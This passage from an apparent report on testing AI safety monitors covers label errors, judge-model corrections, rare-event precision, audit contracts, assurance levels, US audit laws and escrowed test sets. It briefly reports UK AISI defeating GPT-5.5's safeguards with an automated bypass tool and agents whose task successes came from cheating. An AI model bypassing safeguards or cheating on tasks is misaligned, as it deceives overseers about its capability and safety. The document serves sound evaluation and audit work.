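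A report has to state what it counted, such as prompts or answers. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which says that 4 of 328 harmful prompts produced a worse answer than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all. Readers can estimate from the card that between 0.3% and 3.1% of prompts produce such an answer, but they can't work out how many of the answers were bad, which is closer to what users experience.

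### Wrong and disputed labels

If a share e of the cases labelled unsafe are really harmless, a good monitor lets them through and the tester wrongly counts them as misses. The measured detection rate is then (1 − e)D + eF, where D is the true detection rate and F is the true false alarm rate. With 5% of the labels wrong, a monitor with 99% detection and 1% false alarms scores 94.1%, and a perfect monitor scores 95%. A score well above 95% would be a bad sign, because the monitor would have to be making the same mistakes as the labellers.

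Mislabelling unsafe cases as harmless can distort the results even more. If 2% of the cases labelled harmless are actually unsafe, the same monitor appears to have a false alarm rate of 3%, three times its true rate.

A tester can estimate the ceiling by checking a sample of labels. *TamilEOT* (2026) did this for recordings of Tamil telephone calls, where the task is to tell whether a speaker has finished. Two sources of labels agreed on 62.3% of the test clips, and those labels were 99.3% accurate. The labels on the remaining clips were 93.5% accurate, which gives a weighted ceiling of 97.1%. One person did the check by listening to 197 clips, and three of that person's own labels turned out to be wrong.

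Wrong labels tend to be concentrated among the apparent misses. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined images that AI models repeatedly fail to recognise and estimated that 47% of the labels were wrong in one group from a well-known hard test set. It is therefore worth rereading every miss by hand before reporting a rate. But rereading only the misses would bias the result in the monitor's favour, because the tester would remove undeserved misses without finding the unsafe cases that were labelled harmless and that the monitor also let through. The tester also needs to reread a random sample of the cases where the monitor and the label agree.

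Correcting a test's labels can greatly change the results. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which presents a detector of AI misbehaviour, re-examined 300 responses from a test of planted instructions. The official labels marked 211 as successful attacks, and a corrected rule marked 293. The lowest score in the comparison rose from 0.231 to 0.975, although no detector had changed. Since developers gain from corrections like this one, readers need both sets of figures. *Just Ask Jev* reports both and treats the official labels as the main ones.

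Some labels are disputed rather than wrong. *JavelinGuard* (2025), a paper by the developers of a monitor, criticizes a public test set for labeling a request about translating a historical novel as a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its rules. The request is presented as a class assignment, but it ends by telling the model to treat the prompt as its default mode, "overriding all previous requests", so a careful reader could label it either way.

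Disputes of this kind are most common in the cases that matter most to a monitor. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators agreed on every post in a group chosen as safe, but disagreed on 163 of the posts that the social network Bluesky had moderated. A third annotator settled each disagreement. The final labels don't show which posts were decided by a two-to-one vote.

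*Bielik Guard* (2026), which describes a set of Polish-language monitors, records the share of annotators who thought each text harmful. For scoring, it counts a text as harmful if at least 60% did, so one that 55% found harmful counts as harmless. Publishing the shares lets a tester try other cut-offs. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz and Agustoslu, 2026) scores agreed and disputed cases separately. In its tests of social media moderation, larger models tended to do best where people agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized ones where people disagreed. A test that drops the disputed cases could therefore lead a buyer to choose the wrong monitor.

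The most informative report gives the monitor's rates on agreed and disputed cases, along with the lowest and highest overall detection rates that the disputed cases allow. Suppose a monitor catches 190 of 200 agreed unsafe cases, or 95%, and flags 18 of 40 disputed ones. If the disputed cases it flagged were all harmless and the ones it passed were all unsafe, its overall detection rate would be 190 out of 222, or 86%. In the opposite case, it would be 208 out of 218, or 95%. A provider claiming 90% would need a clearer labelling rule to settle the matter, because more cases of the same sort would not resolve how to count the disputed ones.

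Many testers now use a language model as the labeller, and its errors must be corrected for separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both describe a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. People label a small calibration set to estimate how often the model correctly labels unsafe cases (q₁) and harmless ones (q₀). If the model then labels a share p of a larger set unsafe, the true share is about (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1). For example, if the model correctly labels 80% of unsafe cases and 97% of harmless ones, and labels 6% of the larger set unsafe, the estimated true share is 3.9%.

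The corrected rate is sensitive to small errors in the judge's estimated accuracy, so the calibration set has to be large. If the judge recognises 95% of harmless cases instead of 97%, the corrected rate drops from 3.9% to 1.3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator of the correction approaches zero. Having the same judge rate each item repeatedly and taking a vote adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

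### When unsafe cases are rare

Test sets usually contain plenty of unsafe cases, while live traffic may contain very few. Suppose a monitor with 99% detection and a 1% false alarm rate checks a million actions, of which one in 10,000 is unsafe. It catches 99 of the 100 unsafe actions, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 safe ones, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of its 10,098 flags are correct, so its precision is about 1%.

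| Prevalence of unsafe actions | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

Whether 1% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Staff who had to read a hundred reports to find one real problem would soon stop reading carefully. A false alarm does little harm if the flag only makes an agent try another approach.

To raise precision to 50% at the same prevalence, the provider would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01%. Checking such a claim takes roughly 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. For a monitor of rare events, measuring the false alarm rate can therefore take a far larger test than measuring the detection rate, although harmless cases are easy to collect.

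Rarity also makes it hard to estimate the prevalence from the monitor's own flags. In principle, Rogan and Gladen's correction would convert the flag rate of 1.0098% into a prevalence of 0.01%. But if the true false alarm rate were 1.01% instead of 1%, the estimate would fall to about zero, and no realistic test is precise enough to distinguish those two rates.

### Looking for misses in live traffic

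Reviewers can work out a running monitor's precision by reading what it flagged, but its misses are mixed in, unlabeled, with the actions it allowed. The obvious way to find them is to review a random sample of the allowed actions.

Suppose a weaker monitor catches 80 of the 100 unsafe actions in the same million. The other 20 are spread among about 990,000 unflagged actions, or one in every 49,500. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of these at random has a 2% chance of finding at least one unsafe action, and would need to read about 138,000 to have a 95% chance. If the reviewer finds none in 1,000, up to 0.3% of the unflagged actions could still be unsafe by the 3/n rule, which would mean nearly 3,000 misses and a detection rate below 3%.

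Sampling by risk score finds many more misses for the same amount of review. The score can come from the monitor itself, if the provider shares it, or from another model that ranks the unflagged actions by how suspicious they look. Suppose the top 1% of the ranking, about 9,900 actions, contains 15 of the 20 misses. A reviewer who reads 1,000 actions from that group has about an 80% chance of finding at least one miss and will find 1.5 on average. Since the reviewer read about a tenth of the group, each miss found represents about ten misses in the group.

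Those weighted counts estimate the misses among suspicious-looking actions. The reviewer still knows little about the other 980,000 actions, which contain the remaining five misses. A random sample of 100 from that group would almost certainly find none, and if it did find one, the estimate would count it as 9,800 misses. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that sampling only within a region that holds a share w of all inputs reduces the work by a factor of 1/w. But the result guarantees something about all inputs only if the tester has another way to rule out failures outside the region, and for a closed monitor there usually isn't one. Risk scores are therefore much better for finding misses than for proving that few exist.

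### Estimating the total from two detectors

Running a second detector on the same traffic can help estimate how many unsafe actions both detectors missed. Suppose that over a month, after reviewers remove false alarms, the monitor has caught 80 unsafe actions and the second detector has caught 60, with 48 caught by both. The monitor therefore caught 48 of the second detector's 60, or 80%. If those 60 are a fair sample of all unsafe actions, the monitor's overall detection rate is also about 80%, and the total number of unsafe actions is about 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. Ecologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

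The two lists contain 92 different actions, so the total is certainly at least 92, and the monitor's detection rate over that month was at most 80 out of 92, or 87%. The 80% estimate is much less certain because it is based on 60 cases, for which the Wilson interval runs from 68% to 88%, and assumes that the detectors' misses are unrelated.

That assumption is usually wrong in a way that overstates the monitor's detection rate, because actions that are hard for one detector to catch tend to be hard for the other. If there are 200 unsafe actions, half obvious and half subtle, and each detector catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, then each catches 100 and has a true detection rate of 50%. Even if their misses are unrelated within each group, both will catch about 81 of the same obvious actions and one of the same subtle ones. This overlap of 82 gives an estimated total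 of 122 unsafe actions and a detection rate of 82%. The estimated total leaves out most of the subtle actions because neither detector caught them.

Some unsafe actions may be invisible to both detectors, like the file edits that never reach auto mode. A hundred more such actions would change none of the three counts, so the estimate would stay at 80% while the true rate fell to 40%.

The cases that detectors miss follow patterns. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's live quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. An AI judge that scored the conversations was better at noticing faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than faults visible only by comparing several turns. For example,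 one customer mentioned a dairy allergy partway through a conversation and then confirmed an order containing dairy.

Poor judgement was only part of the problem. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate ignored these notes because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A second gate built the same way would have passed the same conversations. With nothing flagged by either gate, there would be no overlap from which to estimate anything.

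The best source to pair with a monitor is therefore one that works differently, such as customer complaints, incident reports or a log of actions that people later had to undo. A second detector built specifically to find what the monitor misses is a poor choice, because it would share few catches with the monitor and make the estimated detection rate too low.

### When nobody may read the traffic

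All of these methods need somebody to read at least some live cases, which privacy terms may forbid. CorrectGuard, which Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in October 2026, uses an outside model to estimate whether each of the monitor's decisions is right. The outside model receives the text and the monitor's yes or no, but needs no access to the monitor's internals. It learns from labelled public data, where people can check the answers.

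To test whether this would work on unfamiliar traffic, Faulkner and colleagues held out one of their 13 public datasets at a time. The outside model learned from the other 12 and then judged the monitor's decisions on the held-out one. They did this for each of their three open monitors, treating them as black boxes. Their baseline was to assume that the monitor is always right, so the baseline's accuracy equals the monitor's. The strongest outside models were versions of GPT-5.4 given ten worked examples.

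| Monitor | Monitor's decisions that were right | Best outside model's verdicts that were right | Gain in percentage points | Held-out datasets with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 58% | 84% | 25.8 | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 11.2 | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 13.6 | 9 of 13 |

The weakest monitor gained the most, as one would expect when a much larger model checks a small one. For Qwen3Guard, the best method helped on fewer than half of the datasets. Cheaper outside models did worse, and one of them, a fine-tuned Llama, gave less accurate results than trusting Qwen3Guard or GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

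Some privacy rules prevent even a machine from reading the text. For these cases, Faulkner and colleagues tried giving a small model a scrambled digital fingerprint of each input instead. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points for GPT-OSS-Safeguard and 0.9 for Granite Guardian, but fell by half a point for Qwen3Guard.

Faulkner and colleagues advise against averaging the outside model's confidence over a month of traffic and reporting the result as the monitor's accuracy. Among the outside models that gave probabilities, even the best one's confidence differed from how often the monitor was right by about 20 percentage points on average. The outside models were better at ranking decisions by how likely the monitor was to be right. In the strongest pairing, the monitor's accuracy was about 37 percentage points higher in the fifth of decisions given the highest confidence than in the fifth given the lowest.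 CorrectGuard could therefore supply the risk scores described above, with a stronger automated checker reviewing the doubtful decisions where people can't.

Live traffic would be a harder test than the 13 datasets, in which the monitors were wrong about a third of the time or more. The best outside model for checking GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged 62% of its wrong decisions and, judging by the averages, roughly one in ten of its right ones. At those rates, if only one live decision in 1,000 were wrong, fewer than 1% of the flagged decisions would be real errors.

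## Testing by an independent laboratory or auditor

Someone reading the detection rate a provider reports for its own monitor usually can't tell whether the provider chose easy cases, or ran several tests and published the best result. An outside tester can remove those doubts, as long as the provider doesn't control the test, such as by supplying the cases or holding a veto over the report. Before testing begins, the contract normally settles how much control the provider has.

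### The claim, the configuration and the access

The parties first have to agree on what the claim means. "This monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions" could refer to an agent's ordinary mistakes or to the actions of a skilled attacker, and a test of one is weak evidence about the other. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* therefore recommends that testers report the context of use, such as whether a test represents typical users or malicious ones.

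OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends testing claims about attackers with the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount on a stated budget. When UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts used Codex to build a tool that carried a bypass pattern from turn to turn and applied it to each harmful request. The attack worked on the whole set of requests. Had the experts tried only simple prompts, their result would have supported a claim only about simple prompts. The playbook also warns against an unrealistically large budget, which can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

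Providers bring in outsiders for several purposes, not all of which involve checking a claim. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) covers the main purposes, based on practice among the leading developers that belong to the Forum. Outsiders may confirm a provider's results by rerunning its tests or reviewing its methods. Rerunning can catch scoring errors, but if the test cases are too easy, the result will still overstate the monitor's performance. Outsiders may instead test the claim with their own methods, which the Forum calls a robustness assessment. They may also only help the provider's staff design tests, in which case the provider could truthfully say it had worked with outside experts even though none of them had checked its results.

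Next, the provider supplies a configuration. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors assess a company's flagship system correctly but miss a riskier one. Companies often run several versions at once, including some with different guardrails for particular customers, so a buyer needs a test of the version it will actually receive. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, asks for one version as close as possible to the planned release, with its safeguards on, and another without safety filters. It then discloses which versions it received.

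Developers and auditors disagree about how much access a tester needs. The Frontier Model Forum wants to protect model weights and training data by giving testers only the information they need. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need deep access to non-public information. The disagreement matters less for checking a detection rate than for checking most safety claims, because a tester can count misses from the monitor's answers alone. The scores behind the answers and a way to switch the monitor off are also useful.

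Checking a very high detection rate or a very low false alarm rate takes thousands of test cases, so the tester may need higher usage limits than an ordinary customer gets. The tester also needs written permission. Brundage and colleagues note that rules against misuse can lead to suspended accounts or legal threats for researchers acting in good faith. This is a particular problem for monitors, since testing them largely means sending content that the rules forbid.

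Brundage and colleagues say that if a provider refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. The report must at least list what the tester asked for and didn't get.

### Who writes the cases and who can stop publication

A test can be only partly independent. UK AISI devised its own attack on GPT-5.5, but OpenAI supplied the harmful requests. Using OpenAI's requests was reasonable for finding out whether the safeguards could be broken, but it would be a poor way to measure a detection rate, which depends heavily on the cases tested.

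Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and pass marks, and to register them before seeing any results. They also want providers to promise not to look at, keep or train on the test cases without permission. SecureBio goes further. It keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and checks whether models do worse on those than on the tasks it has shared. It gives developers only summary scores, so they can't work on the tasks their model failed.

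However, summary scores make it harder for a provider to challenge a mistake. Brundage and colleagues say companies should have a chance to correct factual errors, and for a monitor, many disputes will be about whether the tester labeled an action correctly. A provider can't argue that an action was harmless if it never learns which action the tester counted as a miss. As a compromise, the tester could reveal a random sample of the misses and then stop using those cases in tests.

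The provider may also control whether a tester can publish its work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Under one excerpt, a tester may publish its work only if the use is non-commercial, has OpenAI's written approval and discloses no confidential information without permission. Confidential information includes the tester's own work product and the terms of the contract.

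OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review. The terms in the excerpts give OpenAI the power to block an unfavourable report, and outsiders would have no way of knowing if it did. The excerpts don't show that it ever has. Under the terms in another excerpt, researchers may publish non-commercial results from versions that are already generally available. Under terms like these, someone testing a monitor already on sale would be freer to publish than someone testing an unreleased one.

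SecureBio, by contrast, lets developers see its reports before publication and point out confidential business information, but they cannot have unfavourable results removed. If SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. It has published its own report on GPT-5.5, so OpenAI's terms seem to allow this approach, at least for some testers.

### What the report must state and when it expires

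For tests of safeguards, the OpenAI playbook recommends stating the model behaviour at issue, the safeguard configuration, the attack strategy, the attack tools, and the budget or effort allowed. The budget matters because a failed attack might succeed with more effort. In UK AISI's tests of hacking ability, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at 100 million.

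The playbook also calls for testers to report how they checked for anything that could distort the result. Such checks can greatly change a headline figure. METR, which measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, then about 6 hours after reviewers threw out the successes that came from cheating. For a monitor, the equivalent check is to look at why it blocked each case, since a block caused by a crash or a missing answer isn't evidence of good judgement.

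The playbook's list is better suited to tests of attacks than to tests of everyday accuracy. It omits the false alarm rate, so a monitor that blocked everything could get a perfect score in a report that followed it. A buyer would also need the raw counts, the labelling rule and the threshold. Brundage and colleagues add that a report should state what the audit left out and why, including any access the company denied.

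A test result can go out of date quickly. Anthropic changed auto mode's judging model between March and November 2026, so by November a certificate from March would have described a different monitor. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which each certificate lists the model version, safety configuration and deployment method it covers, and lapses or drops to a lower grade when any of these changes materially. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how big a change should trigger a new test.

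It would be sensible to retest a monitor after even minor changes. The stronger judging model that Yang and colleagues tried in auto mode missed far fewer unsafe actions but raised far more false alarms. A provider might describe this change as a routine upgrade, but rerunning the old cases on the new version is fairly cheap and would have exposed the increase in false alarms. Retesting on a fixed schedule is simpler to administer, and one new certification scheme for AI agents retests quarterly, but a monitor may change several times in a quarter.

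### What a buyer can write into a contract

A buyer can write all of these steps into a contract, although it needs the provider's agreement for most of them.

| Matter | Term to ask for | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Type of unsafe case, minimum detection rate, maximum false alarm rate and number of cases, all fixed in advance | Tester |
| Configuration | The version, instructions, threshold and routing that the buyer will receive | Provider |
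| Access | Enough queries, scores if they exist, an off switch, and permission to send harmful inputs | Provider |
| Cases | Tester writes and labels them; provider doesn't keep them or train on them | Provider and tester |
| Publication | Provider can correct errors and protect trade secrets but can't block findings | Provider |
| Report | Raw counts, labelling rule, attack budget, exclusions and any refused access | Tester |
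| Expiry | Notice of any change to the configuration, followed by a retest | Provider |

A large bank or a government department could probably insist on these terms, but a small firm that accepts a provider's standard agreement online could not. The small firm can still hire a tester to work through its own account, if the provider's rules allow that, but it will get only yes-or-no answers and no warning of changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make audits a condition of buying AI systems, particularly for health and defence. If the resulting reports were public, smaller buyers could use them too.

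### What each assurance level would establish

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much a reader can rely on an audit. They designed the levels for audits of whole companies, but the last column below applies them to a claim about a monitor, assuming the audit included a test of the monitor's detection rate.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access relevant to a monitor | What a reader could conclude |
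|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries, with safety classifiers on or off; an overview of safeguards | The version supplied caught this share of the tester's cases |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | All safeguards removable; internal documents; staff interviews | The deployed version performs this way, and the provider didn't publish only its best results |
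| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access, including weights, with continuous monitoring | The result still holds after later changes, and most attempts to hide problems would have failed |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | The result holds even if the provider is actively trying to deceive the auditor |

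The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most to a buyer. At AAL-1 the auditor largely relies on what the company says, including about which version its customers use. At AAL-2 the auditor checks that the tested system is the deployed one and repeats a sample of the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon.

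The cost estimates are very uncertain, and they cover much more than a monitor. A laboratory that only had to run a few thousand cases through a filter should charge far less. But that test would provide less evidence about whether the whole product is safe. A monitor can meet its claimed detection rate while the product remains unsafe, for example because some actions never reach the monitor.

Few outsiders have done this kind of work. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside assessments examined what models could do and, increasingly, how they tended to behave. Assessments of safeguards were comparatively rare. Some have appeared since, including UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5, but guidance has not kept up. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers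 advice to outside testers on behalf of nine countries and the European Union, but explicitly excludes the testing of safeguards. A laboratory testing a monitor can use the report's general advice, such as checking automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample, but has to develop the rest of its method itself.

### Who chooses and pays the tester

Providers usually choose their own testers and often pay them. OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside testers, though some decline payment. It says that payment never depends on the results. SecureBio accepts funding for some of its work with companies on the same condition and discloses that funding in its public reports.

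That condition rules out the crudest kind of influence, but a tester may still worry that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop their frauds, as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Financial auditors often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of their income as a threat to their independence. An AI tester would struggle to stay under that limit because there are few leading developers to work for.

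A tester that needs early access to unreleased models also depends on the developer's goodwill, and a non-profit that refuses payment can lose access as easily as a paid tester. This is less of a problem for a monitor already on sale, since a tester can buy access like anyone else.

Testers that also sell monitors have a more direct conflict of interest. They gain if a rival's product does badly, and they may unintentionally write test cases that suit their own product, because the same people decided what both the product and the test should cover. JavelinGuard's developers may well have been right to criticise the labels in a public test set, but they were also selling a monitor whose results those labels affected. Testers can also have a reason to favour the product they are assessing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls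 and then assesses its own work.

Disclosing a tester's conflict of interest isn't enough, because readers can't tell how much to discount the results. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to keep assurance work strictly separate from consulting. In a field this small, a buyer may have to use a tester with something to sell. The buyer could then have someone else write and label the test cases, and give little weight to any comparison between the tester's own product and a competitor's.

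The same caution applies when a provider commissions a comparison. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs for the attack tests in which auto mode beat OpenAI's Auto-review. Anthropic chose the tester and could choose whether to publish the results, though nothing suggests that the figures are wrong.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how these arrangements affect the accuracy of audits comes from Indian factories. Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial, run with the state's regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system.

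Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so they had no financial reason to favor the plant. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors in the old system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, when the true share was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit.

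Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. That change is modest compared with the improvement in honesty, but the researchers had changed only the auditing, not the pollution limits.

AI companies also choose and pay their testers, so the conflict of interest is much the same. Re-checks would be easier than in Gujarat, where technicians had to return to a chimney whose emissions might have changed. A second laboratory can send a monitor exactly the same cases, provided that the old version is still available. Suppose a tester ran 300 unsafe cases and recorded 20 misses as catches. A second laboratory that reran 60 of the 300 cases, chosen at random, would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of the 20. A single discrepancy wouldn't prove dishonesty, because monitors sometimes give different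 answers to the same case, but several would be hard to explain.

Other parts of the trial transfer less well. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding it, so an honest report could lead to a penalty. No law sets a minimum detection rate for monitors, so a provider with a bad result faces only its customers' response. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, and the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Finally, the researchers changed several things at once, so it's unclear from the trial whether random assignment or central payment would have worked alone.

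The trial also concerned auditors who misreported simple measurements. Someone testing an AI monitor could be honest and still get the wrong answer because the test cases were too easy or the provider supplied an unusual version of the monitor, and changing how testers are paid would not fix either problem.

One proposal for breaking the financial link, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, suggests that the leading companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. This would resemble Gujarat's central fund only if somebody other than the companies decided who tested what. Meanwhile, a buyer can get part of the benefit by choosing the tester, paying a fixed fee and setting aside some of the budget for a second laboratory to recheck the results.

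### What the law requires as of December 2026

American rules on outside audits are new and mostly not yet in force. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Stan reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is thus a month before the deadline for the standards they might check. Each company also hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the trial.

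Desai complains that the Accord doesn't define auditors' qualifications, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers work, and professional auditors know how to assess controls and evidence, but neither background is enough for every part of the job. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so the formal requirements she favours could bring her firm business, but her point about the missing definitions is fair.

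Illinois has gone furthest in requiring independent audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and review its internal controls for compliance. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

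The Illinois auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose models) and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Finance has such standards, but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Unless that changes by 2028, auditors will have considerable freedom to interpret the law.

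California passed two laws in 2026 that prepare for audits without requiring them. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, one directs a state agency to gather experts and interested groups to develop standards for organisations that verify AI systems. The other creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out audits of AI. Before that bill became law, CalMatters reported that it would bar auditors from taking a job with a company while auditing it, and from auditing a company if a financial or other relationship would impair their objectivity. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards audit requirements. Virginia has only asked a commission to recommend how to license auditors.

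None of these measures requires anyone to test a monitor's detection rate. The Illinois Act comes closest, because it requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. If a developer's framework promised that a filter would catch 95% of requests for help with biological weapons, an auditor would probably need evidence for that figure to confirm compliance. But developers write their own frameworks and don't have to include a number. A developer that promised only to "use classifiers to reduce misuse" could pass an audit by showing that it uses them, without showing how much misuse they detect.

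The law firm Cooley (2026) takes a broader view and tells clients that AI audits involve verifying "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures". That may well include testing a monitor, but the firm's list of the Illinois auditor's duties covers compliance, internal controls, deviations and recommendations, with no test of effectiveness. Nearly everyone who writes about these audits in detail has some stake in them. Cooley advertises its help with such audits in the same article, and Levi and colleagues work for a firm that advises companies on compliance. The Transparency Coalition campaigned for audit laws and advised on the Illinois and California bills. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that carry out assessments, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.

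The Illinois audit duty would also not apply to most monitors. It covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes a small company selling a filter. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deleting the wrong customer's files would fall well short of that, even if an agent's monitor missed most such mistakes. The FTC's rule that companies need evidence for their advertising claims covers more monitors, but it doesn't require the evidence to come from an outsider. For now, a buyer who wants an independent test of a detection rate has to arrange one by contract.

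## Secret test sets held by a neutral party

Even well-written test cases lose their value once a provider can train or tune its monitor on them. The score then shows how well the monitor handles those cases, but is little evidence of how it would handle others. Researchers call this *contamination*. A provider can contaminate a test without meaning to cheat, because it needs examples of attacks to train on and public test sets contain many.

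A monitor can also gain an unfair advantage on cases it has never seen if it was trained on others from the same source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, trained classifiers to spot malicious prompts using 18 public datasets. On unseen prompts from those datasets, one classifier ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one in 99.6% of pairs. The figure fell to 91.2% when Fomin kept one whole dataset out of training at a time and tested on that. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier could often get the right answer by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

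The drop can be much larger for finished monitors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available ones. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard, was right on 91.0% of public prompts but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. This drop suggests contamination but doesn't prove it, because many of the new prompts disguised harmful requests as business or research tasks, which may be harder to judge. Granite Guardian 3.2 lost only 6.5 points on the same prompts, so extra difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

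*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even steeper fall. A detector from the company Protect AI got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data, and zero on 200 prompts from another benchmark. Some of the fall may reflect a change of task, because the detector looks for injected instructions, while the second benchmark consists of plain harmful and harmless requests.

OpenAI advises testers to prefer private or newly written tasks, and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. A monitor that answers only yes or no can't reproduce those details, so testers can't directly check what it has memorised. It is safer to keep the test cases away from the provider.

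### The escrow protocol

In an escrow arrangement, a neutral party holds the test set, the monitor or both until the test is run. A full protocol has five steps:

1. The tester writes and labels the cases, then publishes a commitment, a short digital fingerprint of the finished file.
2. The provider seals one version of its monitor, including the instructions, threshold and routing, and states the detection rate and false alarm rate it claims for that version.
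3. The neutral party runs the set once, following rules agreed in advance for crashes and missing answers.
4. The neutral party publishes the raw counts, whether or not they support the claim.
5. The tester retires the set and reveals some or all of it, so that others can check the labels.

The order stops the tester from dropping awkward cases after seeing the results, and the provider from moving the threshold after seeing the cases. Running the set only once stops the provider from trying several versions of the monitor and advertising the one that scored best by luck.

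### What a commitment proves

To make a commitment, the tester puts the file through a hash function and publishes the resulting fingerprint. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same one. When the tester later reveals the file, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

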